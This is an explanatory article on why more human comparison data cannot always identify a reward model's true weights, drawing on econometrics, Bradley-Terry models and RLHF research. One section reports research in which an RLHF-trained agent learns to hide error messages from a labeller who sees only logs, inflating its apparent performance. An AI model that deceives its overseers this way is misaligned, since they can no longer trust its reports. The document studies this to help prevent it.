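# When more preference data cannot fix a reward model: identification from human comparisons

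## Reward models, comparisons and the meaning of identification

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers train it to predict which of two answers a person will choose, then use its scores to steer an AI system, usually a large language model, towards answers that people would favour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on comparisons, each of which records a prompt, two answers and a human labeller's choice between them. Collecting more comparisons reduces some errors in a reward model, but others persist however many developers collect, because the comparisons lack the information needed to distinguish the right reward from a wrong one. Econometricians, who met the same difficulty in market data about a century ago, call this an identification problem.

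*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics of RLHF, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The labeller chose the second answer, which was correct and also about thirty words longer. This choice alone cannot show whether the labeller preferred the answer for its correctness or its length, though another pair could help if its correct answer were the short one. But if the correct answer is also the longer one in every comparison, a reward model that rewards only correctness and one that rewards only length predict exactly the same choices, and a million more comparisons of this kind will not separate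 them. Their scores will differ later, when the language model produces a long wrong answer.

### Training and using a reward model

Liu and colleagues describe a three-step pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations, which are good answers written by people. They then ask labellers to compare pairs of the model's own answers, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that high-scoring answers become more probable. They maximise the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model. They include the penalty because reward models are imperfect. A search for high scores tends to find answers unlike the ones the labellers compared, and wrong scores do the most harm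 on those answers.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. The remaining layers turn the prompt and answer into a long list of features (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta), and the new layer computes their weighted sum. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also use reward models outside RLHF, to pick the best of several candidate answers, filter training data and search automatically for prompts that provoke bad behaviour. An error in the scores affects all of these uses.

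To get from scores to choices one needs an assumption, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

P(labeller chooses A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

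loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

If the model gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.88, the comparison adds 0.13 to the total. If the probability was only 0.12, it adds 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate training. The formula uses only differences between rewards, which limits what we can learn about the rewards from comparisons.

The mathematics becomes familiar when the reward is linear, a weighted sum w·φ(x, y) of the features φ of prompt x and answer y. The difference between two rewards is then the same weighted sum of the feature differences, the amounts by which the two answers differ on each feature:

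P(A over B) = σ(w·Δφ), where Δφ = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B).

This is ordinary logistic regression, with the feature differences as explanatory variables. Real reward models learn their features along with their weights, but the linear case shows most of what can go wrong.

### The same model in economics

Economists derived this formula from random utility. Each option has a utility with a systematic part, which depends on its measured features, and a random part, which covers everything the analyst did not record. A person picks the option with the higher total. If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two draws follows the logistic distribution, and the choice probability is exactly the Bradley–Terry one. Normally distributed noise leads instead to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using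 Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains. Daniel McFadden made the logistic version a practical tool for economists, beginning with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), and researchers have since applied it to choices of transport, occupation and car. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) traces the methods that now train language models on preferences back to McFadden's logit.

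The ancestry matters because economists wanted to predict choices that their data did not cover. A model that fits the data well is enough to predict whether the next commuter will take the existing bus or the existing train, but predicting how many people will ride a railway that nobody has built requires the actual weights travellers give to trip length and fare. Rawat describes econometrics as a culture of inference, in which the defining challenge is whether data can be used to distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. Reinforcement learning developed as a culture of control, in which simulators supply fresh data with little effort. Reward models come from reinforcement learning but face the econometric problem, because they must score answers that no labeller has seen, and human judgements do not come from a simulator.

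### A running example with two features

Suppose that answers differ in just two respects. Correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Length is measured in units of, say, 100 words. The true weight on correctness is 2 and the true weight on length is 0, so labellers choose a correct answer over a wrong one 88% of the time, whatever the lengths. The analyst does not know these weights, and fits

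P(A over B) = σ(α·Δc + λ·Δl),

where Δc and Δl are the differences in correctness and length, and α and λ are the weights to estimate.

In the running example, correctness is a causal feature because changing it alone changes the reward to be recovered. Length is a spurious feature if it predicts choices in the data, say because correct answers tend to be longer, but is not part of that reward. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) states this distinction as an assumption that changing the spurious features while holding the causal ones fixed leaves human preferences unchanged, so the true weight on every spurious feature is zero. The paper adds that a feature can influence real labellers and still count as spurious if the designers do not want the system to respond to it. The labellers in the running example are indifferent to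 length, so this complication does not arise yet.

Now suppose the correct answer is one unit longer in every comparison. The table gives the probability that a labeller chooses the correct answer under three candidate sets of weights, first for pairs like those in the data and then for pairs in which the correct answer is one unit shorter.

| Weight on correctness, weight on length | Correct answer is longer | Correct answer is shorter |
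|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 (true) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0, 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The first column is all the analyst ever sees. The candidates part company only in the second.

The perfect link between length and quality in the table is a limiting case that real data seldom reach. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in many preference datasets, but the difference in length can be small. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A small average gap does not rule out a strong link between length and quality on some kinds of prompt.

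In practice, some reward models nevertheless weight length wrongly. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer (about 184 words on average), a concise correct answer (about 171) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477). A reward model without a length bias would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded, and none of the five did. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised them. The test shows that length affects the scores wrongly, in either direction, but it cannot show why.

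### The unlimited-data test

Before estimating a parameter, econometricians ask whether it is identified. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, calls a parameter identified if unlimited data of the available type, combined with the model's assumptions, would determine its value uniquely. Schrimpf (2025), in *Identification*, distinguishes this from estimation, which concerns how to learn from a finite sample. Two sets of weights that imply the same distribution of data are observationally equivalent, and no statistical method can choose between them from that data alone.

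By this test the weights in the running example are not identified. With unlimited comparisons, the analyst would learn the 88% exactly and could deduce that α + λ = 2, but every pair of weights with that sum fits the data. The weights are only partially identified, meaning that the data narrow them to a set of possible pairs but not to a single pair. Outside knowledge can shrink this set. If the analyst assumes that labellers dislike neither correctness nor length, α must lie between 0 and 2, which is still a wide range.

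The words "whatever type of data" are important in Lewbel's definition because identification depends on the type of data collected. In 1915 the economist Philip Wright examined what seemed to be an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron, as if buyers wanted more iron when its price rose. Wright explained that the demand curve itself had shifted, and that its shifts had traced out the supply curve. More observations of the same kind would have made the estimate of that supply curve more precise but revealed nothing about demand. To estimate demand, the analyst needs something that shifts supply alone. In the running example, the equivalent is a batch of comparisons in which length varies while correctness stays the same.

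A reward model can predict fresh comparisons accurately without having learned the true reward, since those comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots for which they knew the true reward. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, and these models predicted between 93% and 98% of unseen choices correctly. They then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards. On a task of scratching a person's itch, these robots succeeded 1% of the time, against 97% for robots that maximised the true reward. On a feeding task, the figures were 60% and 99%. In the feeding data, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so its signed and absolute distances to the mouth were closely correlated.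 The reward model learned to use the signed distance, and gave its highest scores for carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

In a third task, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, Tien and colleagues found that removing the irrelevant features slightly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons as well. The data therefore contained weak evidence about the true reward, so this case was not strict non-identification.

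### Three sources of trouble

An estimated reward can be wrong because there are too few comparisons. Suppose the analyst compares correct and wrong answers of equal length, so that only α has to be estimated. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.31 with 100 comparisons and about 0.03 with 10,000, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as more data are added.

It may also be impossible to distinguish the candidates using the data, as when correctness and length always vary together (perfect collinearity). More data of the same kind will not rule out any candidate that fitted before.

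The model may also omit something that matters or have the wrong form. More data then make the estimate more precise, but around a wrong value. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of shoppers who want cold drinks on warm days, in a dataset that doesn't record temperature. Any recorded feature that correlates with warm weather will look like a reason for buying cold drinks. Similarly, if the true relationship is a curve and the analyst fits a straight line, the best slope depends on which part of the curve the data cover, and the analyst can learn little about one part from plentiful data on another. Steinhardt stresses that mis-specification differs from overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in a small sample.

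Moya and colleagues analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons with the same logistic loss but without a separate reward model. Let μ be the average feature difference between winner and loser, and Σ the matrix of average products of those differences. When the differences in score are small, and with a scaling constant set to one, the weights w that DPO reaches on unlimited data satisfy Σw = 2μ. They show that this solution generically gives spurious features some weight if those features differ on average between winners and losers, or if they correlate with the causal features. Both conditions are properties of the distribution, so more comparisons from it do not remove the reliance on spurious features. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) repeats this point.

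"Generically" leaves room for an important exception. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a weight of zero on length, then μ equals half of Σ times the true weights, and the equation returns the true weights as long as length and correctness are not perfectly correlated. The exact logistic regression has the same property. An imperfect correlation between length and correctness therefore slows learning but does not by itself leave a permanent error. A permanent error requires either features that are inseparable in the data or a model that is wrong in some way, and a wrong model is hard to rule out with human labellers and neural networks.

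An experiment with a neural network suggests that the error can persist even with far more data. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plainer account of the same research, describes testing the network on pairs in which the training correlations were reversed. The network's accuracy was about 25%, far below the 50% expected by chance, which means that it was following the spurious features. Accuracy stayed at about 25% when the number of training comparisons was raised from 2,000 to 128,000.

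## Deciding what is to be recovered and what comparisons can show

Developers who want to know whether more comparisons will help must first decide what they are trying to recover. The easiest target is to predict the choices themselves. If new comparisons will resemble the old ones, the three sets of weights in the running example predict them equally well. Ranking new answers to a prompt is harder because it requires the differences between their rewards. Predicting how scores will change when a language model starts to write longer answers requires the weights on individual features, so those features must vary separately in the data and the reward model must include all the ones that matter. A developer may also want to know what people would value on reflection, with enough time and information. That requires a theory of how choices relate to values, which choices alone cannot supply.

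Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. A reward that misstates a person's intentions is acceptable if the aim is to imitate that person and the reward helps the imitation, but not if the aim is to learn what the person wants.

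### Reward differences within a prompt

Suppose labellers have compared the same two answers so often that the analyst knows the probability p of choosing A exactly. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. A choice rate of 88% gives a reward difference of about 2. The two rewards themselves remain unknown, because rewards of 2 and 0 lead to the same choice rate as rewards of 102 and 100. Since both answers respond to the same prompt, the constant added to their rewards can also differ from one prompt to the next. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. According to Liu and colleagues, analysts either impose a normalisation or interpret the reward model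 only through the rankings it produces. A normalisation, such as making the scores for each prompt average zero, is a convention and adds no information about what people want.

Comparisons can also determine the difference in reward between answers that nobody compared directly. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's is 2 higher than C's. This works only if a chain of comparisons joins the answers. If labellers compared only A with B and C with D, the rewards in each pair are known only up to a separate constant, so the data can't show how A compares with C.

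The same arithmetic yields a test of the Bradley–Terry model. In the example, the model implies that labellers choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of rewards can reproduce all three choice rates. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that rewards fitting a connected set of comparisons exist only if the log-odds around every closed loop add up to zero, and that they are then unique up to one constant. Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models. Some loops had sums that differed from zero by more than sampling noise could explain, so a single score per model is only an approximation for those votes.

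In RLHF, the chains of comparisons are mostly indirect. Nearly every pair of prompt and answer is unique, so the reward model has to connect answers through the features they share. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one answer to another, notes that if the training data compare code only with other code, the reward model's rankings of code against other kinds of text have no basis in the comparisons.

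### Features of the prompt

Some features, such as topic or difficulty, depend only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the same value of such a feature, so the difference between them is always zero. If the reward is linear, the feature's weight is multiplied by this difference, so any weight fits the data equally well.

A prompt feature affects the choices only if it changes the effect of something in the answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing. Suppose z measures conciseness from 0 to 1 and the reward is −10(z − γ)², where the ideal γ is 0.8 for summaries and 0.4 for stories. Labellers compare a concise answer (z = 0.8) with a looser one (z = 0.4). For a summary, the rewards are 0 and −1.6, and labellers choose the concise answer 83% of the time. For a story, the rewards swap and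 they choose it 17% of the time. An analyst who pooled equal numbers of comparisons from both tasks would find that labellers chose the concise answer half the time, and might conclude that nobody cares about conciseness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think that prompt features rarely act in the purely additive way that would let an analyst ignore them.

### The scale of the reward

Reading a difference of 2 off a choice rate of 88% relies on the logistic formula. Suppose instead that the analyst assumes only that a larger lead makes a choice more likely:

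P(A over B) = Φ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where Φ is some unknown increasing function. Doubling every reward and stretching Φ to match now gives the same choice probabilities, so the data no longer fix the scale. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the answers affect the choice only through one number. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, brings it to the training of language models. Taking differences cancels the per-prompt constant, as before, and the unknown Φ absorbs the scale.

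Kallus shows that if prompts have at least three answers, and the differences between them are varied enough, unlimited comparisons determine the reward up to a constant per prompt and one overall scale factor. Under these conditions, Φ can hide only a rescaling of the reward differences, because the differences have to add up. A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, so any transformation m of the differences must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). The only increasing functions that do this multiply by a constant. The analyst can therefore still learn that A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C. In the running example, the analyst can still learn the ratio of the length weight to the correctness weight, and whether either weight is zero.

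Whether the missing scale matters depends on the training procedure. The scale does not affect which of several answers scores highest. In reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, doubling the rewards is equivalent to halving the penalty, so the model moves further. Kallus instead fixes the total distance the model may move, so the solution does not depend on the scale.

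### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turn this reasoning into a general procedure in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The analyst first groups all the rewards that would produce the same data. Unlimited data can identify the right group, but not the right reward within it. The analyst then works out what each reward in the group implies for the intended use, and the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result.

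Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine a constant added to all of that prompt's scores. This doesn't matter when the scores are used to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, or in the usual reinforcement learning step, which shifts probability between answers to the same prompt. It does matter if a developer filters training data by keeping every answer that scores above some threshold, because the filter may keep poor answers to one prompt and discard good answers to another.

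Skalse and colleagues developed the procedure for agents that act over many steps, where labellers compare recordings of behaviour and the total reward is a sum over the steps. Comparisons of complete runs cannot rule out a change to the reward called potential shaping, which adds an amount when the agent enters a situation and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. Over a complete run these amounts cancel, except for a starting amount that is the same for every run. Infinitely many rewards therefore fit the data, but the same behaviour is best under all of them.

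That reassurance holds for the environment in which labellers made the comparisons. The comparisons don't constrain rewards for events that could not happen there, and a new environment may make those events possible. Rewards inferred from demonstrations are even less reliable in a new environment, because they can be wrong when only the probabilities of events change. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 3 and −1, so both pairs fit the same demonstrations. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the averages become 1 and 2.6. econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, the documentation of a software package for estimating rewards from behaviour, warns that two rewards can fit the same observed behaviour but imply different behaviour once the environment changes.

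A more immediate failure occurs in tasks that can end early. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal, and so should get there quickly. Labellers compare segments of equal length. Adding 2 points to every step raises both segments' totals by the same amount, so every choice probability stays the same. But the agent now gains 1 point per step and does best by avoiding the goal for as long as possible. The comparisons therefore cannot distinguish between two rewards that lead to opposite behaviour. If every run had the same length, the extra points would not change the agent's best plan, which may be one reason why researchers often make tasks run for a fixed time. Skalse and colleagues prove a more favourable theorem for comparisons of partial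 runs because they allow segments of different lengths, which would reveal the added constant.

Knox and colleagues propose a regret model, in which labellers prefer the segment that falls less far short of the best possible play, rather than the one that collects more reward. If adding a constant to the reward changes the best play, it then also changes the predicted choices, and they prove that unlimited comparisons would determine the optimal behaviour under this model. In a delivery game played on a grid, the regret model also predicted people's preferences better than the standard one. But it assumes labellers can recognise good play, which is less plausible where they lack expertise. The problem of early endings does not arise for a language model whose whole answer receives a single score, because each answer counts as one step. It could arise for an agent that decides when to stop,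 if the reward model scores every step.

Labellers who never make mistakes would provide less information than those who sometimes do. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning w points and losing 10. A labeller who compares outcomes without error will rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether w is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only when w is 11. If labellers make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model predicts, their error rate reveals w. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. The caution is justified, because a Bradley–Terry labeller comparing outcomes 10 points apart would make a mistake only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

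### Giving choice rates a causal reading

The results so far concern rewards for answers that labellers have compared. Developers usually want to know what would happen if they changed an answer, for instance by making it shorter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a problem of causal inference, of the kind that arises in medical trials. The prompt and the two answers play the part of the treatment, and the labeller's choice is the outcome. Each labeller has a potential choice for every pair they might have seen, but the data contain only the choice for the pair they did see. Observed choice rates reveal the potential ones under these assumptions:

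- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the labeller would make when given that prompt and those answers.
- No confounding: nothing unrecorded influences both which texts a labeller sees and which answer the labeller prefers. Labellers who write their own prompts can violate this.
- Overlap: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Overlap cannot realistically hold for individual texts because there are far too many of them. The paper therefore also assumes latent sufficiency, meaning that the reward depends on the text only through a limited set of features. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of those features. Under these conditions, the probability that a labeller would choose A over B in an unseen pair equals the observed choice rate among pairs with the same features.

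In the running example, overlap fails if no correct answer is shorter than its rival. If the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and length, the analyst can still calculate the choice rate for combinations that never occurred, provided the differences in correctness and length do not always vary together. The calculation is only as reliable as the assumed formula. Latent sufficiency is harder to check, since a feature that nobody recorded does not appear in the data.

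### Choices and values

Even when all these assumptions hold, they support conclusions only about what people would choose. Suppose the labellers in the running example do favour length after all, with a weight of 0.5. Between two correct answers that differ by 100 words, they pick the longer one 62% of the time. Well-chosen comparisons would identify that 0.5, but they would not show whether the system should be rewarded for length. Perhaps the extra words explained something useful, or they made the answer look thorough to someone in a hurry. The developers have to judge which it is, and so whether length counts as spurious.

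Xing makes the gap between choice and value explicit. The target is a deliberative reward, the value a person would assign after taking in everything relevant. The choice depends on it through attention and habit:

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (difference in deliberative reward).

β measures how much attention the labeller gives to what matters, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring a familiar format. Suppose a correct answer should score 2 points higher than a wrong one, but β is 0.25 and the wrong answer's polished format adds 1 to the log-odds of the labeller choosing it. The log-odds of choosing the correct answer are then 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5, so the labeller chooses it 38% of the time. If the labeller's attention and liking for polish stay the same across comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and the log-odds around every loop of comparisons sum to zero, but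 the learned reward still ranks the wrong answer first.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most labellers are right about every pair. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose labellers choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three pairs ranks B above A. A choice rate near 50% is ambiguous for a similar reason. The answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious flaw that is hard to spot.

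Xing also proves that for any candidate rewards, some set of habits would reproduce the observed choice rates exactly. The result holds for any rewards because it allows a separate habit for every pair. Assuming that habits depend only on, say, length and format would narrow the possibilities, but that assumption would have to come from something other than the choice data.

### Labellers who make mistakes

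Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the same argument about human behaviour in general. They split a person into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The actions alone are consistent with any reward, because some planner would always produce those actions from that reward.

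Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not remove this excess freedom. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple, such as that a person wants nothing and acts by rote, or that their only desire is to do exactly what they in fact do. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it, and the mirror image needs only a slightly longer program. For comparisons, the mirror image is a labeller who prefers wrong answers and reliably picks the one they like less. The Bradley–Terry model excludes this labeller by assumption.

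One objection is that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics, where preferring simple explanations seems to work well. A physicist could also "explain" every event with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens. The objection is strongest against the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture and support only informally. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might turn out to be the sensible explanation. A possible answer is that the sensible explanation must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, and it is not obvious that a short description of the behaviour contains that information.

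The dispute matters less for reward models than it might appear. It is easy to accept that labellers usually try to pick the better answer, and this assumption rules out the mirror image, in which they consistently pick the answer they think is worse. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few such "normative assumptions", the rest could be learned from data. It is harder to distinguish a labeller who values length from one who is swayed by it without valuing it, because both are trying to pick the better answer and can make identical choices.

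### Labellers who see only part of what happened

A labeller may also reason well but see only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI agent that installs software while the labeller sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If a clean log makes the labeller too optimistic, standard RLHF rewards the agent for hiding its failures. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a suspicious labeller takes this silence as a sign that the agent skipped the job. RLHF then favours long, detailed logs that the labeller would rather not read. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF recovers how good the agent's behaviour looks to the labeller. The authors prove that if each course of events always produces the same observations and the resulting behaviour is not truly optimal, the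 agent must be inflating its apparent performance, sacrificing too much real performance to justify itself, or both.

Part of this error comes from assuming that the labeller saw everything, so Lang and colleagues consider an analyst who knows exactly what the labeller believes after each observation. The analyst can then infer from the labeller's choices the belief-weighted average value of the events that could have produced an observation. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had switched off the error messages. If the labeller considers the two equally likely and values the observation at 5, the true values could be 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. Some of the rewards that fit the choices would still encourage the agent to hide errors. In the example with the long logs, by contrast, the structure of the task removes the ambiguity,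 and an analyst who models the labeller's beliefs correctly can recover the total reward of each run up to a constant.

Lang and colleagues tested this remedy on four versions of the two examples, with simulated labellers. Standard RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in all four, and the version that took account of the labeller's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, since their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about the labeller's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Outside a simulation, however, someone has to find out what labellers believe, and beliefs may differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap judgements of the log with some expensive judgements based on full information, or letting labellers question the system about what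 it did, though questioning helps only if the answers are truthful.

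## Checking that the features vary separately

Even if labellers see everything relevant and choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, an analyst may be unable to recover the weights on individual features. This happens when the answers in the data never differ in one feature without also differing in another. The problem is easier to check for than most because doing so requires only the answers, not the labellers' choices.

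### The rank condition

With unlimited comparisons, we can learn the difference in reward for every kind of pair in the data. If the reward is linear, each kind of pair then gives one equation, in which the weights times the feature differences equal the known difference in reward. The weights are identified if only one set solves all the equations.

EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of the software documentation mentioned earlier, gives the condition for this. No combination of feature differences may be zero in every comparison. More formally, there must be no list of numbers v, apart from all zeros, for which v·Δφ = 0 throughout the data. The proof is short. If such a v exists, then

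(w + v)·Δφ = w·Δφ + v·Δφ = w·Δφ

for every comparison, so w and w + v predict the same choices. Conversely, if two different sets of weights fit the data equally well, the difference between them is such a v. The requirement is called a rank condition because it means that the table of feature differences, with one row per comparison and one column per feature, must have full column rank.

In the running example, Δφ = (1, 1) in every comparison, so the combination v = (1, −1), correctness minus length, is always zero. Subtracting v from the true weights (2, 0) gives (1, 1), and subtracting it again gives (0, 2), so all three candidates fit the data equally well. Their predictions differ only when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one, where they give the correct answer an 88%, 50% and 12% chance of being preferred, respectively.

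The failure affects only predictions about answers that differ in the missing combination. If answers also differ in politeness, which varies independently of correctness and length, the comparisons still identify the weight on politeness. The analyst can then trust the model's choice between two answers that differ only in politeness, even though the other two weights remain unknown.

Checking the features two at a time can miss the problem. Suppose an analyst records the length of the reasoning in an answer, the length of its conclusion and its total length. If the two parts vary independently and by similar amounts, each has a correlation of about 0.71 with the total, which may not look alarming. Yet the total equals the sum of the two parts in every comparison, so the analyst cannot determine the three weights separately from the data.

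The condition is harder to meet if the weights may differ between kinds of prompt. Suppose correct answers are always one unit longer in mathematics and one unit shorter in factual questions. With equal numbers of each, correctness and length are uncorrelated in the pooled data. If length has the same weight in both subjects, the two choice rates determine the weights of correctness and length. If the length weight may differ by subject, the choice rates give only two equations for three unknowns. A correctness weight of 1, with a positive length weight in mathematics and a negative one in factual questions, then fits as well as the true weights. A neural reward model can easily express such a pattern, so the analyst should check the features within each kind of prompt as well as overall.

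### When features nearly always move together

If a correct answer is sometimes shorter than its rival, even if only rarely, the rank condition holds and we could recover the weights from unlimited data. In practice, we also need to know how many comparisons it takes to estimate them.

Suppose every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, with lengths one unit apart, and the analyst shows them in random order. If the correct answer is the shorter one in a share ε of pairs, the correlation between the differences in correctness and length is ρ = 1 − 2ε. After n comparisons, the variance of the estimated weight on either feature is about

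1 / (n × 0.88 × 0.12) × 1 / (1 − ρ²).

The first factor is the variance without any correlation. The second, the variance inflation factor, is how many times larger the correlation makes it. The table converts this factor into the number of comparisons needed to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

| Share of pairs in which the correct answer is shorter | Correlation ρ | Variance factor | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
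|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 1 | 950 |
| about 1 in 5 | 0.63 | 1.7 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.99 | 50 | 48,000 |
| none | 1 | infinite | no number is enough |

Overcoming a moderate correlation therefore takes few extra comparisons, but overcoming an extreme one takes many. With 10,000 comparisons and a correlation of 0.99, the correct answer is shorter in only about 50 pairs. The other 9,950 determine the sum of the two weights to within a standard error of 0.03. Only the 50 exceptions provide information about the difference between the weights, so its standard error is 0.44, the same as if the analyst had collected only those 50 comparisons. When there are more than two features, ρ² is replaced by the share of variation in one feature difference that all the others jointly predict.

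Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how correlation between features affects a reward model trained on real text. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each answer has a score from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and another for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label each pair of answers. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, which differed in how strongly the gap between two answers' truthfulness scores correlated with the gap between their instruction-following scores. The reward model was a small neural network that received a language model's numerical summary of each text, without the scores. They tested it on new pairs like the training ones, and on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better,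 where the correlation was −0.8.

| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on pairs like the training ones | Accuracy on pairs where the scores conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly moves, so a developer who looked only at that column would notice little wrong. With no correlation, the gap between the columns is already 4.8 points, probably because the rewards are closer together when the two scores conflict. The correlation raises the gap to 9.8 points. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

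Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain the decline geometrically. When one answer has both the higher truthfulness score and the higher instruction score, any positive weights predict the choice correctly, so only pairs where the two scores favor different answers help to locate the true weights. If the score differences follow a bell curve, the share of these conflicting pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the differences. The share is half at ρ = 0 but only 14% at ρ = 0.9, or about 2,150 of the 15,000 comparisons.

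They stress that the experiment illustrates a statistical difficulty, not strict non-identification. Every training set contained conflicting pairs, so unlimited data could in principle have revealed the weights. Because they kept the number of comparisons fixed, their results don't show how quickly more data would close the gap. The numerical summaries may be a second cause, since they seem to have conveyed the two scores only in part. Apart from ties, the labels contained no noise, yet accuracy stayed below 70% even on ordinary pairs.

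### Reward models that learn their own features

For a neural reward model, what matters is whether the comparisons determine the scores, including the scores of answers unlike those in the data. The weights are not worth identifying because, as EconIRL points out, shuffling a network's hidden units changes the weights without changing any score. Many networks can agree on every compared pair but disagree elsewhere, and the architecture, starting point and training procedure then determine which one the developer gets.

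The linear case shows how this happens. In the running example with perfect correlation, suppose both weights start at zero and the model is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With length in hundreds of words, both weights rise at the same rate and training stops at (1, 1). This model gives a short correct answer a 50% chance of being preferred to a long wrong one. If the analyst measures length in tens of words, the same gap becomes 10 units and the length weight rises ten times as fast as the correctness weight. Almost all of the reward then comes from length, and the prediction is 12%. With length in thousands of words, it is 88%. All three models fit the data perfectly, and their training differed only in the unit of length.

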